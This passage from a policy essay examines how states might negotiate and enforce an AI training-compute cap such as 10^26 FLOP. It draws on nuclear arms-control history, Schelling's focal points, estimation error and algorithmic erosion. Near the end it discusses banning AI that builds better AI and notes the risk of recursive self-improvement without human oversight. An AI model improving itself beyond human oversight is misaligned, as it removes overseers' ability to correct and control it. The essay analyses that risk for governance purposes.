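The treaty also shows that announcing a start date in advance can encourage a rush, as it could with a freeze on compute. In a memorandum, Kissinger told the weapons agencies to plan to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976, the earliest start date the United States would accept for the ban. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. Some of these came before the treaty, so the memorandum is better evidence of a rush than the counts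 are.

The treaty finally entered into force in 1990, after the two sides added much stricter verification. For tests above 50 kilotons, the other side could now measure the yield with a cable in a hole drilled near the explosion.

### Splitting the difference over inspections

The clearest case of splitting the difference comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. Negotiators had to decide how many members of a 51-seat council must approve an inspection of a suspected test. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to start, but China feared that other countries would use them for spying.

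Proposals ranged from one-third of the council (17 votes) to three-quarters (39 votes). By the final stage, two options stood out, a simple majority of 26 and China's two-thirds majority of 34. The negotiators settled on 30, halfway between them.

Thirty is also the only multiple of five from 26 to 34, so the parties could have chosen it because it was round or because it split the difference. Two accounts in the collection by Schuessler and van der Rijt differ on what China proposed, which might help to show which reason mattered. According to Brown and Zartman, China first proposed three-fifths of the council, or 31 votes, and the parties then adopted 30. According to Mordechai Melamud and Rudolf Schuessler, China proposed 30 itself. If Brown and Zartman are right, the parties' last step was to move from a simple fraction to a number that was both round and the midpoint.

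The midpoint depended on which offers counted as the starting positions. The midpoint between the most extreme proposals would have been 28. The United States had also favoured a rule under which an inspection would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it, so a simple majority was already a concession. When one party moves early towards a reasonable position, the other side may then ask to split the remaining difference.

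Brown and Zartman point out that a party can use this tactic more than once. If one side offers the midpoint, the other can propose to split the difference between that offer and its own last position, which here would have meant 28 votes. The figure of 30 may have held partly because it is rounder than 28.

Negotiators who split the difference can settle on a number that isn't round. In the talks on the North American Free Trade Agreement, the Americans wanted to require that 65 per cent of a car be made in the region, and the Canadians would not go above 60. They agreed on 62.5. Two states that proposed compute caps of 10^26 and 10^27 might accept 5.5 × 10^26 if each could present it at home as meeting halfway.

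### New START and the thousand-warhead idea

In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed that a new treaty would limit each side to somewhere between 1,500 and 1,675 strategic nuclear warheads, and between 500 and 1,100 missiles and bombers to deliver them. The New START treaty of 2010 then set the limits at 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, of which 700 could be deployed.

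Troitskiy reports that senior negotiators found these ceilings easy to agree on, and that neither side regarded 1,550 warheads as a major concession. Monitoring was more contentious. The range for warheads included the rounder numbers 1,500 and 1,600, and 1,550 is not its midpoint. The 800 limit is exactly halfway between 500 and 1,100, but the 700 limit is not. Because only one of the three limits is a midpoint, they are weak evidence that the negotiators split the difference.

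American and Russian officials have also considered limits around a power of ten, 1,000 nuclear warheads. Troitskiy describes two popular arguments about the fewest warheads a nuclear superpower could keep. One is that it needs at least as many as all the smaller nuclear states combined, and the other is that it needs about ten times as many as any one of them. Both arguments put that minimum at about 1,000. In 2013 Obama proposed cutting deployed strategic weapons by up to a third, which would have left just over 1,000. Russian officials had earlier mentioned 1,000 as the lowest number they could consider.

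American and Russian officials had the same power of ten in mind, but their governments did not agree on it because Russia objected to American plans for missile defence. A compute cap of 10^26 could also fail because of a separate dispute, such as one over chip exports or inspections.

### Comparing the cases

Most of these numbers are round only relative to the range the parties were still considering. This fits the proposal by Albers and colleagues that people choose a level of precision that leaves three to five options. Steps of 50 leave three options between 100 and 200 kilotons, including 150, and four between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads, including 1,550. These cases suggest that 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be a serious candidate if two states had narrowed a compute cap to between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

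These cases are much weaker evidence of how states would narrow the range in the first place. The American figures for the test limit ran from 50 to 600 kilotons, a factor of 12, whereas the caps in draft compute treaties differ by a factor of 1,000. In these cases, roundness never led rivals to choose between numbers a factor of ten apart.

The table sets out how well each of the four sources explains each number.

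| Agreed number | Roundness | Existing forces | Splitting the difference | Technical need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleship ratio of 5:5:3 (1922) | Partly | Yes | No sign | No sign |
| 10,000 tons per cruiser (1922) | Yes | Yes | No sign | No sign |
| SALT I freeze on launchers (1972) | No | Yes | No | No sign |
| 2,400 and 1,320 at Vladivostok (1974) | Partly, for 2,400 | Unclear | No sign | Unclear |
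| 150 kilotons (1974) | Partly | No | Possibly | Yes |
| No intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Yes, if zero counts as round | No | No | No sign |
| 30 votes for an inspection (1996) | Partly | Does not apply | Yes | No sign |
| 1,550 warheads (2010) | Partly | Unclear | No sign | Unclear |

Three of the eight agreed numbers clearly came from existing forces, more than from any other source, but eight cases are too few to support a ranking. The sample also consists of well-known agreements chosen with hindsight, and it leaves out talks that collapsed over a number. Some numbers have two sources. The cruiser limit was both a power of ten and slightly above the size of an existing ship, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Someone who already knows the agreed number can also usually find a midpoint or a convenient unit that makes it look natural, as the 55 per cent at Vladivostok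 illustrates.

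## Whether a numerical limit would hold

Schelling's ideas help explain how rivals might settle on a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but he also gave a strong reason to doubt that they would keep to it. He believed that when rivals limit a conflict without a formal agreement, the limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, and a cap of 10^26 differs from one of 1.1 × 10^26 only in degree.

### Schelling's argument against limits of degree

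Applied to compute, the argument runs as follows:

1. No court or police force stands above rival states, so each keeps to a limit only while it expects the other to.
2. They can share that expectation only about a limit that differs in kind from everything near it.
3. Training compute is continuous, so no cap differs in kind from a slightly higher one.
4. A compute cap will therefore fail.

Schelling's first example was poison gas, which Germany and the Allies did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. "No gas" was a simple enough rule for each side to guess that the other had it in mind. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been sensible. But allowing "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and when, which the two sides had no way to discuss.

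Schelling argued that both sides in the Korean War could recognise a ban on atomic weapons, but that a limit on their size would have been much harder to keep because no size was an obvious place to stop. By the late 1950s the smallest nuclear weapons could do roughly the same job as heavy artillery, and he still thought that "none" was the only limit on their use that both sides would recognise.

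Even if breaches can be detected, a numerical limit may not hold. Schelling thought that a limit was stable only if crossing it was a dramatic act that left both sides unsure whether they could find another. A government that used one small nuclear weapon, for example, could not count on its enemy to assume that it would stop there. Training a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP when the limit is 10^26 is not a dramatic act.

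The two examples are weak evidence that only limits of this kind can hold. The gas limit was partly explicit, since many of the warring countries had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned its use. Schelling also described a test in which people would separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize if their answers matched. He predicted that only simple, all-or-nothing limits would produce many matching answers, but reported no results.

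He also conceded that a difference in kind need not be physical. Atomic weapons, he wrote, were set apart by "a powerful tradition that they are different". Even a parallel of latitude could serve as a limit if no more obvious line was available. The 38th parallel had divided Korea since 1945, though it looks no different on the ground from the 37th.

A number could become a real boundary if governments and developers treated it as one for long enough. 10^26 is a weak candidate because legislators wrote it into law as a reporting threshold, and developers have lawfully trained larger models. A power of ten that no developer has reached would be a better candidate, perhaps 10^28, which would permit much larger runs than any so far.

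### What a written agreement changes

Schelling's requirement that every limit differ in kind covered tacit agreements and those that come from "partial or haphazard negotiation". A compute treaty would be neither, since it could state the limit, define how to count operations and give inspectors access to data centres. Rivals have accepted numbers such as 150 kilotons that they would never have reached without negotiating, so the requirement is too strong for a written treaty.

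A written limit does not settle how governments will respond to a breach. Suppose inspectors report that one government's model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^26. The treaty makes this a violation, but the other government still has to choose between ignoring it, protesting and resuming its own larger runs. Each side has to guess how large an overshoot the other would treat as ending the agreement. This returns them to tacit bargaining, where limits of degree, such as a compute cap, are weakest.

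Drafters could write the responses to a breach into the treaty. For example, an overshoot of up to 20 per cent might lead to consultations, and a run above 2 × 10^26 might allow the other side to suspend the treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had an understanding like the first for slight, unintended breaches. But these extra thresholds are also matters of degree, and a state that wanted a little more compute could aim to exceed the limit by just under 20 per cent every time.

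### Whether a power of ten can be a stopping place

The other main reply is that some points on a continuous scale do stand out. Schelling gave the example of a bargainer who has been demanding 60 per cent. If he comes down to 50, he can hold firm there, because 50 looks like a deliberate choice. If he comes down to 49, the other side will assume that he is still making concessions.

Likewise, a government that had been demanding 10^25 could come up to 10^26 and refuse to discuss 1.1 × 10^26. This is a good reply for the negotiations, but it is less convincing once the treaty is in force and the parties have to judge each other's training runs from imperfect evidence.

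The wide spacing between powers of ten makes large violations easier to detect. Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than 5 about one time in twenty. Suppose a government has estimates this accurate and accuses its rival only when an estimate exceeds 3.2 × 10^26, halfway between 10^26 and 10^27 in terms of the exponent. The table shows how often it would accuse its rival, assuming that errors in the exponent follow a bell curve.

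| Actual size of the rival's run (FLOP) | Chance of an accusation |
| --- | --- |
| 10^26 (lawful) | 8% |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 14% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 29% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 71% |
| 10^27 | 92% |

A government would usually miss a rival's 30 per cent overshoot of the limit, though it would rarely miss a jump to the next power of ten. If it did accuse the rival of the smaller breach, the rival could plausibly blame the method used to estimate the compute. Even an inspector with the developer's records might have trouble confirming the breach, because the two standard ways of calculating a model's training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average.

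Limits spaced more closely than a factor of ten would be harder to enforce because measurements of compute are imprecise. If the government wanted to catch a move from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 and set its threshold for an accusation halfway between them, about a third of the time it would wrongly accuse a rival that had trained exactly at the cap.

Very little would stop a gradual slide from 10^26 to 10^27. The figures 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 are fairly round, but no law uses either as a threshold, and a state that had already tolerated 1.8 × 10^26 would struggle to explain why 2 × 10^26 was different. At the recent rate of growth, runs would become ten times larger in about 17 months. For about the first eight of those months, estimates of their size would more often than not stay below the level that triggers an alarm.

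Schelling thought that a limit gains authority when neither side is confident of finding another one if it fails. This protects the equal split, because there is only one, and the ban on nuclear weapons, because nobody could say where the next limit would be after the first use. Powers of ten lack this protection. Their regular spacing makes them easy to agree on, but it also makes a limit of 10^26 less frightening to abandon, because everybody can see that the next limit would be 10^27.

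A numerical treaty may be less brittle than the main inhibition on nuclear weapons, which Schelling feared might disappear with their first use. A compute treaty could survive a breach of 10^26 if the parties regrouped at 10^27. However, the limit would then be ten times higher, and both parties would know that a breach had worked once.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Even a cap that both sides obey allows steadily more capable models, because developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after 1/log₁₀(r) years a fixed cap allows capabilities that originally required ten times the capped amount. MIRI cites an estimate of r = 3, which gives about 2.1 years.

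Newer estimates disagree about the rate. MIRI adds, without giving a figure, that the trend appears much faster in more recent data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

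| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a cap to lose a factor of ten | What a run of 10^26 FLOP would match after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 3.6 years | A run of about 2 × 10^27 today |
| 3-fold (cited by MIRI) | 2.1 years | A run of about 2 × 10^28 today |
| 10-fold (illustration) | 1 year | A run of 10^31 today |

The lowest rate probably understates how quickly a cap near the frontier would erode. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, one ten-millionth of 10^26, and studied only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs but much more in large ones. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which would slow the erosion.

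A lower cap is stricter at the start and might also stay effective for longer. If a method only helps above 10^25 FLOP, it would weaken a cap of 10^26 but do nothing for developers under a cap of 10^24.

A cap could also speed up its own erosion. Companies that may not train larger models would have a strong incentive to research better methods. To prevent this, MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as compute. Developers could use only pre-treaty algorithms in monitored training runs. That would slow the erosion if it worked, but inspectors would have to read the training code, which companies guard more closely than the number of chips they own.

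### What OpenAI's loss data imply

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that seemed to show AI progress speeding up sharply. The figures measure log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave in advance to each word or piece of a word in a text.

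In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then at a rate of about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right answer had been rising by 2 per cent a year and was now rising by 17 per cent a year.

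The figures show loss by date but not how much compute each model took, so they don't establish that compute caps now erode seven times faster. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, and anyone drafting a cap should want that too. If OpenAI's newer models predict better because they are larger, a cap would have prevented the improvement. If the improvement came from new methods or data instead, a cap would have lost its effectiveness faster than the older estimates suggest.

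The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and increased the size of its runs at the same time. If so, much of the steep fall was a one-off catch-up, and the part that came from larger runs would not be an argument against a cap.

Broader measures of what models can do don't show the same sudden break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. The steep part of the curve also covers less than a year at one company. These data are therefore a reason to watch the rate of erosion closely, but they don't provide a new rate for the table.

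The next few years could still be worse for a fixed cap than the last few. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal is for companies, but states could adopt it too. A limit on loss would automatically account for better pretraining methods, because a developer whose model reached the limit with a tenth of the compute would still have to stop there.

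A limit on loss would erode too, because it does not cover what happens after pretraining. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

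In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download and estimated that, among models with the same loss, scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so a limit on loss might roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed those companies to work harder on the later stages of training.

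In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

A developer could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text so badly that it would pass any limit on how low a model's loss can be. They still think such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development.

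A limit on a model's loss would also lack most of what makes 10^26 attractive to rival states. Loss depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so governments would have to agree on both before a given number meant the same thing to each of them. No loss value stands out the way a power of ten does, and nobody outside a few companies has an intuitive sense of the scale.

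### Keeping the number or revising it

If negotiators leave the cap at 10^26 FLOP, everyone can remember it, but after two years it may permit models that would have taken 10^27 FLOP to train when the cap was agreed. If they lower it to keep the permitted capability constant, a threefold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency would take the cap to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. None of these figures is easy to defend against a slightly higher one, and the parties would have to bargain over each of them.

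Revising in whole powers of ten is a reasonable compromise. A cap of 10^26 would fall to 10^25 after about two years and to 10^24 after about four, so it would always be a round number. But the cap would be too loose for most of each period. Parties would have to start at 10^25 to avoid ever permitting more than today's equivalent of 10^26.

Each step down would also be painful because it would immediately cut the compute allowed for a single run by 90%. A state that had just trained a model at the old cap would keep its advantage if it could still use that model. Smaller runs are harder to detect, so each reduction would make the treaty harder to verify.

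The parties might disagree about whether to raise or lower the limit. Officials who call a reporting threshold provisional usually expect to raise it as ordinary models get larger, and a state that wanted more compute could argue that better safety methods justified a higher cap as well. But if the cap became less effective over time, that would be a reason to lower it. If the treaty required both sides to consent to any change, the cap would probably stay the same even as it weakened.

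A schedule in the original treaty would avoid some of this. For example, the cap could be 10^26 until the end of 2028 and 10^25 after that unless both sides agreed to keep the higher figure. The parties would bargain once, and the limit would then tighten by default. But they would have to guess the rate of erosion in advance. At the rates in the table, the first step should come after anywhere from one to three and a half years.

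### Limits that differ in kind

If a cap is hard to hold because it is a matter of degree, the obvious alternative is a ban as simple as "no gas". The table lists several candidate bans and the question an inspector would have to answer for each.

| Limit | What an inspector would have to find out | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No run above 10^26 FLOP | How many operations the run took | Chip counts, electricity records, training logs |
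| No AI that builds better AI | Whether AI did the research behind a model | Internal messages, code histories, records of what AI systems did |
| No model with a "precursor" trait | Whether the model can do what the list forbids | The finished model and tests that both sides accept |
| No algorithm newer than the treaty | Whether the run used any later method | The training code |

US Representative Greg Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Such a ban would not need a numerical limit, and better algorithms would not weaken it. It would also directly target one of the main dangers. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

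The clear version of this ban would be "no AI in AI research", but developers already use AI this way. MIRI cites anecdotal evidence that AI systems are beginning to speed up AI development significantly inside companies. A ban that allowed AI to help under human supervision would be closer to "some gas", because negotiators would have to decide how much of the work AI may do and whether approving hundreds of changes a day without reading them counts as supervision.

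A restriction on automated research would be very hard to check. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but automated research can use the same data centres as a company's other work, so satellite images would show nothing unusual. MIRI expects that restrictions on research would become harder to verify if AI systems that can do such research became widely available. A breach might be dramatic in Schelling's sense, but only if the rival found out.

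The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one listed "precursor" trait. Most abilities come in degrees, so someone would still have to decide how much of an ability is enough to count. Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Evaluators also can't test for a trait until a model exists, and MIRI warns that a dangerous model may by then be impossible to contain.

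People on AI forums have looked for a simpler yes-or-no test for models, like asking whether a weapon is nuclear. One suggestion is to ask whether the model is big. An outsider who knows nothing about algorithms can ask that, and a truthful answer gives a rough idea of the danger. But deciding what counts as big still requires a number.

A treaty could also combine the two kinds of limit by banning AI that builds better AI and using compute to decide which models to inspect. For example, it could require the developer of any model above 10^26 FLOP to show inspectors whether people or AI had designed it. A small overshoot would then matter less, because exceeding the threshold would only trigger an inspection. These inspections would miss self-improving systems below 10^26 FLOP, and more such systems could be built below that threshold as algorithms improved.
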